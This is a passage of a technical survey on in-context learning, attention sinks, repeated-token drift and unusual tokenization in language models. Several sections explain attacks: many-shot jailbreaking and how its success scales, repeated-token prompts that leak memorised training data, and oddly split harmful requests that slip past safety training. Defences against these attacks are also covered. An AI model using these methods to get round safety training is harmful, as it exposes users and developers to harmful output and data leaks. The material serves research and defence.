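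A model can also infer a pattern and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned unrelated common words to the cells of an invisible grid. The prompt listed the words in the order of a random walk between neighbouring cells. After enough steps, the model's internal vectors mirrored the grid, with words in nearby cells having more similar vectors than words in distant ones. Because the assignment was random, the model must have inferred the layout from the prompt.

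Four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, reliably continued the walk when it was already part of their own reply. They did poorly when it was in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer. The vectors reflected the grid's layout about equally well in both cases, so the models had the information but failed to use it after those extra tokens.

In a harder test, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule such as "move two cells down". If "lamp" is directly above "tax", and "tax" is directly above "river", this rule turns "lamp" into "river", although the two words never appear next to each other in the walk. On a grid of 16 words, the open models reached about 40% accuracy both for this rule and for moving one cell down. Picking a random neighbour would score 33% on the one-cell rule. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates,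 some models exceeded 75%, so their main difficulty was using a layout they had inferred themselves.

Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some did much better when the words lay along a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models got almost everything right when the prompt stated the coordinates.

These results limit what researchers can predict from a model's internal state. The open models usually can't answer questions about the grid, even when researchers can find it in the models' vectors.

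### From useful examples to harmful ones

On simpler tasks, adding examples tends to help. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) gave models up to about 2,000 examples of questions or customer requests sorted into categories. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by up to 50.8 percentage points, and by 36.8 points on average for a version of Llama-2 with an 80,000-token window. Two larger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, were tested on only one dataset, where they also improved but levelled off early.

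Bertsch and colleagues think models mostly look up relevant examples rather than combine all the examples into one general rule. To test this, they let each example attend only to nearby examples, while the new case could still attend to all of them. Accuracy stayed nearly the same.

Attackers can use the same ability to get around safety training. In many-shot jailbreaking, which researchers described in 2024, the prompt contains a long run of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, followed by a real request. A safety-trained model usually refuses if there are only a few examples, but with enough of them it may continue the pattern. Dialogue is common in pretraining text, but safety training may have included very few conversations in which the assistant has already complied dozens of times.

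### The power law

Earlier work found that the likelihood of the bad response follows a power law in the number of examples. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the same relationship in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The general form is:

L(n) = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, and L(n) is the average negative log-probability of the bad response, so a lower L means a more likely response. The other terms have these roles:

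- C sets how unlikely the response is when there are few examples. With one example, L is C + K.
- The exponent α sets how quickly L falls as examples accumulate.
- K is a floor that L approaches but never goes below.

If K is zero, a plot of log L against log n is a straight line with slope −α and a height that depends on C.

The table below uses invented values to show what happens when a defence changes each term. It treats e^(−L) as the probability of the bad response.

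| Model | C | α | K | 1 example | 10 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.8% | 13% | 37% | 60% |
| Higher C | 8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 13% | 37% |
| Lower α | 4 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.8% | 6% | 13% | 24% |
| Higher K | 1 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.8% | 3.0% | 3.9% | 4.4% |

Doubling C makes the bad response about 55 times less likely after one example, which would look like a success in a short test. But the attacker can restore the original probability with ten times as many examples. Lowering α makes each further example less useful, but the number of examples would stop mattering only if α were zero. Raising K limits the attack at any length, so with K at 3, the probability can never exceed 5%.

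A smooth law therefore helps a developer forecast the failure. They can measure L with a few dozen examples, extend the line and estimate the prompt length at which bad responses become common. They could then limit prompt length, though this would inconvenience users with long documents. But forecasting the failure doesn't fix it, and an attacker can make the same calculation. Earlier work found that fine-tuning mostly raised C and left α unchanged, so it delayed the failure without preventing it.

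### A Bayesian explanation

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer a reason why safety training might have this effect. They treat the model as if it starts with a prior probability for each behaviour that could be producing the text, then updates those probabilities after every example. With one bad and one good behaviour, their law implies:

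odds of bad behaviour after n examples = (ρ_bad / ρ_good) × (P_bad / P_good)^(kn)

The ρ terms are the prior probabilities, the P terms are the probabilities of an example under each behaviour, and k measures how much the model learns from each example. Suppose k is 1, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, and each example is twice as likely under the bad behaviour. Ten examples multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes the two behaviours about equally likely. If safety training lowers the prior odds by a factor of 1,000, the attacker needs only ten more examples.

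Arora and colleagues fitted their law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the prior on harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the model still became almost certain that the prompt called for harmful behaviour. They found a similar pattern in small models trained on artificial data, where modest fine-tuning changed the prior much more than the model's knowledge of each behaviour. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, changed more of that knowledge.

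The existing data don't show which law is right. Across seven instruction-tuned models, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.168 for the power law, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet the two laws can give very different forecasts. In the power-law table, when the bad response was made 55 times less likely at the start, the attacker needed ten times as many examples. In the Bayesian example, when the prior odds were lowered by a factor of 1,000, the attacker needed only ten more examples. When Arora and colleagues fitted both laws to the first 5% of each curve from their artificial data, the Bayesian law predicted the rest better, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062. Extrapolating far beyond the tested lengths is still risky.

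### Defences tested in 2025

Ackerman and Panickssery tested two defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which can read about 8,000 tokens. The first was input sanitization, in which the company hosting the model removes the special markers for user and assistant turns from anything a user types, so an attacker has to invent substitutes. The second was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and attacks that ended in an appropriate response.

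The table gives the percentage of responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate. Except in the first column of results, each prompt contained as many bad examples as would reliably fit, up to 48.

| Test set | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Sanitization | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 95 | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 99 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
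| Harmful requests, set 3 | 99 | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insulting the user | 98 | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

Sanitization was enough for harmful requests but not for insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked partly because a small model has trouble recognising invented markers as turns in a conversation. If so, sanitization helped by keeping the trigger condition from being met, and a more capable model might be easier to fool.

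Fine-tuning also flattened the line, contrary to the earlier finding. On the insult prompts, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so extra examples no longer made an insult more likely. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the improvement to including attacks with invented markers in the training data. But on the first set of harmful requests, the slope was still −0.011 after fine-tuning. They estimate that the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times this model's context window but only a sixteenth of the longest inputs in LEAPS. Training on longer attacks might raise this limit, but they did not test this.

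The defence had few side effects. The model refused harmless requests less often, and it learned a harmless task from examples as well as before. But in long harmless conversations, the judges more often preferred the original model's replies. Fine-tuning can therefore suppress one kind of continuation without disabling in-context learning in general, at least in a small model.

### When a model treats examples as something to continue

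How a prompt presents bad examples can matter as much as their number. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether bad advice on one subject leads to bad answers on others. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, then asked it mostly unrelated questions. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 1% when the advice appeared in documents to consult, but was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the same advice appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers.

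Further tests showed that the model needed both a bad pattern and a cue to continue it. A question-and-answer layout had no effect if the prompt labelled the answers as negative examples. But when the researchers told the model to continue the style of the financial documents, the rate rose from 0% to 68%. The same instruction had no effect with safe documents.

Grok 4.1 was also susceptible, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. In Gemini, the effect was strongest with two to eight financial examples and weakened in longer prompts as the model refused more often. The power law predicts a steady rise instead. Both results can be correct, because Liu and colleagues measured how bad behaviour spreads to unrelated questions, while the power law describes responses of the same kind as the examples. Still, a developer can't assume that every effect of bad examples grows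 with their number.

Liu and colleagues also tried a system message, an instruction from the developer that takes priority over the user's, telling Gemini to treat the examples as untrusted evidence. Without it, prompts that explicitly asked the model to continue the bad advice produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. With it, none of the 105 responses for each combination of subject and attack were misaligned. They did not test attacks designed to get around the message.

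## One token repeated many times: a first-position detector that misfires

When asked to repeat one word, such as "poem", hundreds of times, some language models do so for a while and then drift into unrelated text. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT sometimes drifted into passages memorised from its training data. Although the word is familiar, pretraining text very rarely contains hundreds of copies of it in a row.

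Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, give several examples. A run of "poem" led Llama-1 into a passage about the United States in the 19th century. After 50 copies of "as", Pythia-12B explained the steps of 3D printing in words that resemble a web page in its training data. (The resemblance is loose, and many pages explain 3D printing in similar terms, so this is weak evidence of a leak.)

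The failure is surprising because an induction head should promote "poem" after every "poem". Yona and colleagues trace the failure to a different mechanism, which normally finds the first token of a text.

### Attention sinks

The attention a head gives to different positions must add up to 100%, even if nothing in the text is relevant to that head. Most models put the surplus on one position, normally the first, whatever token is there. This position is called an attention sink.

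A head that attends to the sink, here the first token, adds very little to the residual stream. In *Attention Needs to Focus*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the vectors that heads in Qwen3-4B take from each token of "Once upon a time, in a land far, far away". The vector for "Once" had a length of 0.46, while those for the later tokens ranged from 2.6 to 4.8.

Models depend heavily on this arrangement. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with models that save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens. Once the first few tokens dropped out of memory, a measure of prediction error rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping just four of them fixed the problem.

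### How the first token gets its mark

Llama-2 has no direct signal for the first position, so it has to compute which token is first. According to Yona and colleagues, it does this in two steps.

The first step happens in the first attention layer, where heads tend to score a token low against itself and higher against any other token. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. The attention output at that position therefore contains only the token's own content, while the output at later positions is normally a mixture. This difference is so clear that a single neuron in the next feed-forward block separates first tokens from later ones perfectly.

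In the second step, one or two "sink neurons" in an early feed-forward block respond to the mark by adding very large values to the token's vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how this happens in Llama-2-7B. In the few entries of the vector that grow, the block's output is approximately:

output ≈ λ (s · h)²

Here h is the vector that enters the block, s is a fixed direction, and λ is a very large number. The term s · h measures how far h points along s. Squaring this term gives a token that scores 0.9 a value 81 times as large as one that scores 0.1. The first token scores high because it attends only to itself, so early attention layers transform it the same way in every prompt.

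Before each attention layer, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. In the first token's vector, a few enormous entries dominate the rest, so the rescaled vector is nearly identical in every prompt. Later heads can learn to attend to it.

Sun and colleagues tried every vocabulary entry in the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, at least 98% of entries produced the very large values. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their starting values.

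Many current models build sinks through these large values, but a model can learn to build them in another way. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that sinks consistently appear in the layers after the enlargement and argues that it causes them. But when Sun and colleagues trained a model with an extra rescaling step, its largest value fell from 3,818 to 520, while sinks remained about as common.

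### Why a long run looks like a first token

Suppose a prompt Sₙ has k prefix tokens, such as an instruction, followed by n copies of a token x. Let S* be a text that consists of x alone. Yona and colleagues prove that as n grows, the model's vector at the last copy of x approaches its vector for x alone:

‖T(Sₙ)_last − T(S*)‖ → 0 as n → ∞

T stands for the whole model, and the bars measure the length of the difference between the two vectors.

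The detector misfires because the repeated tokens dilute the last token's attention to the prefix. If k prefix tokens are followed by n copies of x, and the last token gives every position the same attention score, the prefix receives k/(n + k) of the attention. A 10-token prefix gets 50% when n is 10, but only 1% when n is 990. The rest goes to the copies of x, whose vectors are identical, so their average is that same vector. When n is large, the attention output is therefore almost the same as if x had attended only to itself, as a first token does.

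Attention scores are rarely equal in practice. Heads in the first layer of Llama-2 attend more to tokens that differ from the current one, so they probably score the prefix higher than the copies. The table shows the share of attention a 10-token prefix would receive if all scores were equal, and if the prefix scores were higher by 5, an invented margin.

| Copies of x | Equal scores | Prefix scores higher by 5 |
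|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 99% |
| 90 | 10% | 94% |
| 990 | 1% | 60% |
| 9,990 | 0.1% | 13% |

A preference for the prefix delays the dilution but can't prevent it, because the scores have a limit and the number of copies doesn't.

The proof for one layer follows the same reasoning. Let p be the prefix's total share of attention, v the vector that heads take from x, and r the length of the longest such vector for any token. The attention output is a mixture of prefix content, with weight p, and v, with weight 1 − p, so it differs from v by at most 2rp. The share p is at most k × e^δ / n, where δ limits how much the scores can differ, so the output's distance from v shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The proof extends this result to many layers by assuming that a small change in a layer's input causes at most a proportional change in its output.

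The theorem also suggests why the model changes the subject. If the final vector is nearly the same as for "poem" alone, the next-token probabilities must be nearly the same too. The model then continues as if it had received a one-word text with no instruction. But the theorem describes a limit and doesn't give the number of copies needed for a real model to get close to it. It also doesn't explain why the new text is sometimes memorised training data, which Yona and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

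### Evidence from inside the models

Yona and colleagues checked the convergence in Llama-2 by giving it a short prefix followed by 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla". The output of the first attention layer moved towards its output for the same token alone. The vectors after the sink neurons also grew longer with the number of copies, until they were nearly as long as the vector for the special marker that normally opens a text. In later layers, the copies drew about as much attention as a normal first token.

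To find the cause of this resemblance, the researchers set the sink neurons to zero while Llama-2 processed inputs with 1,200 repeats. The vectors for both the opening marker and the repeated tokens shrank, so the same neurons enlarge both. But repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" didn't create sinks in Llama-2, and the researchers don't know why.

They also found sink neurons in three models besides Llama-2-7B. Creating sinks took about 1,000 copies of the repeated token in Llama-2-7B, compared with 450 in Llama-1-7B, 1,200 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But the exact behaviour of the first attention layer was unique to Llama-2, so the account of how a token is marked is less certain for the other models.

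Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested the trigger condition more directly. In ordinary text, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, then measured the share of heads that gave this token more than 30% of their attention on average. That share rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B, from zero to 51% in Qwen2-7B and from zero to 47% in Pythia-1B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. Intervening in three early layers produced at least 90% of the effect in every model. Changing the position information attached to the first token made little difference.

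An attention output that contains only one token's content therefore seems to trigger the mechanism. In ordinary text, only the first token reliably produces such an output, but a long run of identical tokens comes close, and the mechanism then runs at the wrong positions.

If there is no prefix, the theorem's difference is zero for a run of any length, so every copy should get the mark immediately. Kiya and colleagues tested this with sequences of 64 identical tokens and no opening marker. In Llama-3.2-3B, every position had the very large values, and attention was spread across all the positions. When they inserted one different token near the start, the positions before it kept the large values and those after it returned to normal. Llama-2 and Qwen2 behaved similarly, but the pattern was weaker in Mistral and barely visible in Pythia-1B.

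Fu and colleagues found the same thing in Qwen3-4B. When they replaced the fairy-tale opening with 15 copies of "sink", the vector that attention heads took from each copy had a length of about 0.46, the same as for "Once".

They also found that GPT-2 keeps its normal sink when given repeated tokens. This fits the theorem, which covers only models where position affects the attention scores but not the content that heads move. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so two copies of the same token never have quite the same content.

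### A patch for the sink neuron

Yona and colleagues used this account to design a small patch to the model. As the model processes a prompt, the patch copies the sink neuron's activation at the second token, where the neuron is normally quiet, to every later position. It applies the same value to each token the model generates. The first token therefore remains a sink, and no other token can become one.

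The patch slightly hurts performance on standard tests. Averaged over five benchmarks, scores fell by 0.3 percentage points in Llama-1-7B and 0.7 points in Mistral-7B-Instruct, and rose by 0.2 points in Llama-2-7B. The largest single loss was 1.8 points, for Llama-1 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Mistral did slightly worse on all five benchmarks. The benchmarks consist mostly of short questions, so they are unlikely to reveal any harm to performance on long documents.

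The benefit is harder to judge, because the researchers showed it on example prompts and did not measure how often the patch prevents drift. The patch also relies on the second token being unmarked. If a prompt had no opening marker and began with the repeated word, the second token would probably already be marked, and the patch would copy the mark everywhere.

Inputs without exact repetition can cause the same error, so a filter for repeated tokens is not enough. The patch is more general because it acts on the neuron rather than the text. But it leaves the dilution in place, and Yona and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully remove the underlying weakness.

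### Repetition can help at one position and hurt at another

Much shorter runs can also have unexpected effects. *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) used prompts that began with up to 30 copies of a common noun, such as "river". One version measured the probability that the model would predict the same noun immediately after the run. The other added the start of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", and measured the noun's probability after that.

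Immediately after the run, the probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off by about 20. After the new sentence, it usually rose at first and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability was 22% after 3 copies but 6.5% after 30. The average probability peaked before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models tested. In the other model, SmolLM2-1.7B, it was still rising at 30.

Wang gives more weight to another statistic, the drop from each word's highest probability to its probability at 30 copies. This drop was positive in all 13 models, but it can never be negative, because the highest probability is chosen from a set that includes the one at 30 copies. Random variation alone would make the average drop positive. The average curves are better evidence, and they also turned downwards in 30 of 42 tests in Spanish, Chinese, German and French.

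Wang tested four models with the 30 copies of the noun replaced by other words. With the original 30 copies, the noun's probability had been between 4% and 26%. With random words, or with 30 copies of "table", it was below 0.1%. Words with related meanings made the noun's synonyms more likely, but the noun itself reached only 1% to 3%. Thirty copies therefore still raise the noun's probability, but often by less than three or five copies do.

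In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the noun became less likely as the run grew from 3 copies to 30, even though the share of the final position's attention that went to the run rose from about 11% to 47%. The decline therefore isn't due to the model ignoring the run. It would make sense if the copies had become sinks, which draw attention but contribute little. But Yona and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of copies, far more than 30, so the cause may be different. Wang mentions sinks as one of several possible explanations, and the measurements can't distinguish between them.

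More copies strengthen the effect on the next word but not always on the following sentence, so behaviour after repetition is harder to predict from a single test. Because the experiment used single nouns, it doesn't show whether repeating a whole instruction has a similar effect.

### What newer models do

Newer models still have trouble with repetition, but they often fail in a different way. *Copying Under Repetition* (October 2026) found that leading models that copy random strings accurately fail on repetitive ones. Asked to copy strings of 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 wrote too many characters in one case, stopped early in another and returned nothing in a third. None of these replies drifted into unrelated text.

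*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) likewise found that accuracy fell as strings contained more repeated segments. These errors probably have more to do with the model failing to track its position in the string than with attention sinks. In a run of identical characters, an induction head finds a match at every position, so its matches don't show how many characters are left to copy.

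*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash still stopped repeating the token and drifted into other text when researchers got past its safeguards, while GPT-5-mini kept repeating. The paper did not try to extract training data, but it cites earlier results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which drifted in 44% of 3,750 attempts. Only 0.35% of the tokens in the resulting text were verbatim training data.

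A model that doesn't drift may still mark the wrong positions internally, as the measurements on Qwen3-4B show. Developers may have blocked such requests or trained the model to stop early, but neither would change the mechanism.

Some newer models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, add a learned constant to the total by which each head divides its attention scores, so the shares given to real tokens no longer have to add up to 100%. Suppose all scores are equal and the constant is worth three tokens. In a run of one repeated token, the first copy then puts 1/4 of its attention on itself, while the tenth puts 10/13 on the ten copies so far. The two outputs differ in strength, so later layers can tell them apart. Fu and colleagues found that gpt-oss keeps its normal attention pattern on repeated tokens.

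Another design, gated attention, lets each head turn down its own output, which removes the main reason for having a sink. In the models that Sun and colleagues trained, gates that depended on the current token's vector nearly eliminated both sinks and very large values, with little effect on prediction error. But like the heads in gpt-oss, these heads still divide their attention among all the tokens in the text, so a long enough run of one repeated token can still leave little attention for a short instruction.

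## Reading garbled text: unusual word splits and machine-written nonsense

A tokenizer splits a text in only one way, called the canonical tokenization. The same vocabulary allows many other splits, because a word with its own token can also be spelled out in smaller pieces or single letters. Pretraining uses almost only canonical splits, so any other split is outside the pretraining distribution, even if the text is ordinary English. Anyone who runs the model can feed it a non-canonical split, which someone who only types text can't do. Non-canonical splits also arise when developers change a tokenizer after pretraining.

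Automatic search can find a different kind of garbled input, which looks like noise to people but has a definite effect on a model.

### One word, three splits

The vocabulary of Llama-2-7B contains "advanced" as a single token. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, compared it with two ways of building the word from smaller tokens:

| Split | What the model predicts next |
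|---|---|
| advanced | Ordinary continuations |
| ad + vanced | Almost the same as for the whole word, such as "technology" |
| advance + d | "raft" and "iet", as if "d" had started "draft" or "diet" |

Only the split that follows English grammar fails. To measure such failures, the researchers compared the model's internal vector at the last piece of a split word, near the end of the network, with the vector for the whole word. The model's top prediction matched its prediction for the whole word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits where the two vectors were most alike, and 24% of the time in the fifth where they were least alike.

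### How a model puts a word back together

Models must regularly join word pieces during training, because even canonical splits are often arbitrary. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2 receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

The same process works on splits that the tokenizer would never make. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took single-token words from Wikipedia text, cut them at random into two to five pieces and checked whether the vector at the last piece was closer to the whole word's embedding than to any other. In Llama-2-7B, it was for more than 80% of the words at the best single layer, and for 93.2% in at least one layer. With typos instead, the figures were about 40% and 66%. Typos also change the letters, so they remove information that a clean split keeps.

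The model represents real words differently from invented ones. Kaplan and colleagues made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of real words. A simple classifier told the two groups apart with 89% accuracy from the vector at the last piece, but only 61% from the vector at the second-to-last piece. The model therefore seems to detect that a word is complete, and not just that its pieces often occur together.

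Busigin and Pinter traced how models reassemble split words, using pairs of two-piece words that share a piece. For example, Llama-2 reassembles "po" + "or" well but "err" + "or" badly. The last piece is the same, so the difference must come from the first piece, through attention. The researchers copied the attention output of the model's second layer from the successful run into the failed one. Across 6,409 such pairs, this moved the final vector 53% of the way towards the word from the successful run, so the model partly processed "error" as "poor".

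Other pairs share the first piece, such as "fo" + "lder", which works, and "fo" + "od", which doesn't. For these pairs, copying the attention output had almost no effect (1%), but copying the output of the feed-forward block in the same layer moved the vector 53% of the way. Attention therefore carries a signal about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the last piece. In "fo" + "od", the signal arrives intact but the combining step fails, so the fault is in what the mechanism does rather than in what triggers it. The same two steps appeared in twelve models from eight families, although some models spread them over more layers.

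The two papers disagree about how the model combines the pieces of a split word. Kaplan and colleagues think it looks the word up in an inner lexicon stored in its feed-forward blocks. Busigin and Pinter think it calculates the result without a lookup, because the quality of the reassembled word changed smoothly, with no threshold, when they scaled the block's output up or down. But they scaled the output after any lookup would have happened, so this test can't rule one out.

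Whichever account is right, failures are fairly predictable. Busigin and Pinter trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on activations from a model's early layers. Given one split the model would reassemble well and one it wouldn't, the probe ranked them correctly 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% in natural text.

### Performance on 20 English benchmarks

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested whether models can still do useful work when every word of the prompt has an unusual split. They ran three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, once with random splits and once with single characters. The table gives the average share of its normal score that each model kept:

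| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The stronger models' scores fell less, and finer splits generally lowered scores more. Scores held up better when the model wrote a short answer than when it picked from a list of options. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because models write their answers in canonical tokens, so a model that writes more soon has some normally tokenized text to continue from.

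These percentages overstate how much ability the models kept on multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns points. On ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option science questions, OLMo-2's score fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text was split into single characters. By the researchers' measure it kept 43% of its score, but guessing alone would earn about 25%. Counting only the points above guessing, it kept 19%. The results for Qwen are more convincing because they hold on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where guessing is useless. Its score there fell only from 87.3% to 78.8%.

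### Tasks where an unusual split helps

On some tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did better with a split it had never seen in training:

| Task | Canonical split | Alternative split |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 10-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |
| Identifying what a piece of code does | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Counting letters in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Writing words whose initials spell an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |

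For arithmetic, the alternative was to group the digits from the right. Llama's tokenizer groups them from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Grouped from the right, it becomes 8, 492, 079 and 913, and each group counts billions, millions, thousands or ones. The groups are all familiar tokens, and only their boundaries are new. The other three tasks used single characters, which give the model direct access to spelling. (Re-splitting can also get around a glitch token, because the pieces may be ordinary tokens.)

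A mechanism learned on the familiar, canonical split can therefore work better on another split that presents the relevant information more clearly.

### Why base models reply in nonsense

All these results come from instruction-tuned models. When Zheng and colleagues gave character-level prompts to base models, the replies were garbled, and at most 32% of the words in them were among the 10,000 most common English words. One reply was still on topic despite its misspellings. When a user who liked to host guests asked for a recipe, the base model wrote that it was "glade" to hear that the user enjoyed "haviin gauests".

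Most of the improvement came with the first stage of instruction tuning, so the researchers repeated that stage on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and varied the details. After normal tuning, 79% of the words in its replies were common English words. The share was 7% when the researchers left out the markers that separate the user's turn from the reply, and 18% when they kept the markers but made each example by cutting a single text in two. The model apparently has to learn that a reply is a separate turn, not a continuation of the prompt.

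Zheng and colleagues explain this as a conflict between two abilities. Base and instruction-tuned models both recover the meaning of oddly split words, but they also process those words as misspelled. A base model continues this apparent pattern and produces misspellings, whereas an instruction-tuned model has learned to reply fluently however the user writes.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. When asked to repeat an oddly split word and correct any typos, the base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. The models then had to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but oddly split. The base model scored 48.2% and the tuned model 55.8%, where guessing would score 50%. This fits the explanation, although a model that was poor at spotting misspellings would score about the same on the second task.

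If the explanation is right, two learned mechanisms keep running on the unfamiliar input. One correctly reassembles the words, but the other, which continues patterns, responds to a pattern of misspellings that isn't there and spoils the output. Instruction tuning would then work by stopping the prompt's apparent style from spreading to the reply, not by improving how the model reads the prompt. A developer who looked only at the base model's output would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't read the input at all.

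### Less robust in other languages

English is a favourable case. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages on six tasks. On average, performance fell by these proportions:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
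| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 12.3% and 20.6% in Zheng and colleagues' English tests. The losses across languages were about twice as large, though the tasks were different.

Models lost more in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces per word, even though they get more practice at joining small pieces in those languages. These languages also tend to have less training text, and Ghosh and Jyothi did not separate the two factors. Prompt length does not fully explain the loss, since most of it remained when they used only splits within 5% of the canonical length on one benchmark.

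Model size helped a little. On a question-answering task, the loss from random splits fell from 14.6% in Qwen3-4B to 10.8% in Qwen3-14B.

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 1,100 English science questions, with up to 30 differently split copies of each. They describe this as an effective remedy, but it did not narrow the gap between canonical and random splits. Average accuracy across all the languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with canonical splits and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random ones. Training on 30 identical canonical copies of each question reached 81.2% and 73.7%, so most of the improvement came from extra training on the task, and the varied splits added about one percentage point.

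Unusual splits matter for safety because a model can still understand a harmful request split this way but fail to refuse it. Ghosh and Jyothi cite earlier work in which deliberately chosen splits of harmful requests got past safety training, although only in English. A company that hosts a model can remove this risk by turning the tokens back into text and splitting it again in the canonical way.

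### Nonsense that models can read

Re-splitting doesn't help when the text itself is garbled. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used an automatic search to turn ordinary sentences into strings that people can hardly read. The search favoured strings from which two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could reconstruct the original sentence. These strings typically contain many of the original words in a different order, surrounded by symbols, code fragments and unrelated words.

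The researchers then asked questions about these strings in normal English. One set of questions concerned invented companies and people, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Another consisted of 100 simple arithmetic problems. As a control, the researchers shuffled the words of each original sentence and inserted punctuation. The table gives average accuracy for five models that had played no part in the search, including GPT-4o:

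| Questions | Original text | Shuffled with punctuation | String from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entities | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Simple arithmetic | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The questions about invented entities are a weaker test than the arithmetic problems, because if a string contains only one company name, a model can give that name without interpreting the rest. To solve the arithmetic problems, the model must match each number to its object, and it was still twice as accurate with the strings from the search as with the shuffled text. Since both versions start from the same words, the search must have added something useful, perhaps a better order or tokens that indicate how the words relate.

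In another control, the researchers kept only the most influential 30% to 70% of the words, and accuracy on the arithmetic problems never exceeded 28%. This comparison is less fair because deleting words can remove a number the answer depends on.

Duan and colleagues propose that models first pick out the relevant words and then infer how they fit together. To test the first step, they removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's final vector changed. Removing words from the original sentence usually changed it more than removing the noise around them.

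Their evidence for the second step is weaker. They found that the model's vectors for the garbled and original versions became more alike as it processed the question that followed. But in these models a position can draw only on earlier positions, so the question can't change the vectors for the garbled text itself. The comparison must therefore use later positions, where both inputs contain the same question, and that alone might make the vectors more alike.

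The ability doesn't depend on instruction tuning. After seeing eight solved examples in normal English, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B correctly answered 38% and 42% of the garbled arithmetic problems, compared with 71% and 87% of the originals. Zheng and colleagues also found that base models can recover meaning from unusual input.

### Training on garbled instructions

Duan and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn from such strings. They took 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, shortened the instructions, and replaced them with garbled versions while leaving the answers unchanged. They then fine-tuned three base models and measured average accuracy on a mix of standard tests:

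| Instructions used in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Garbled by the search | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
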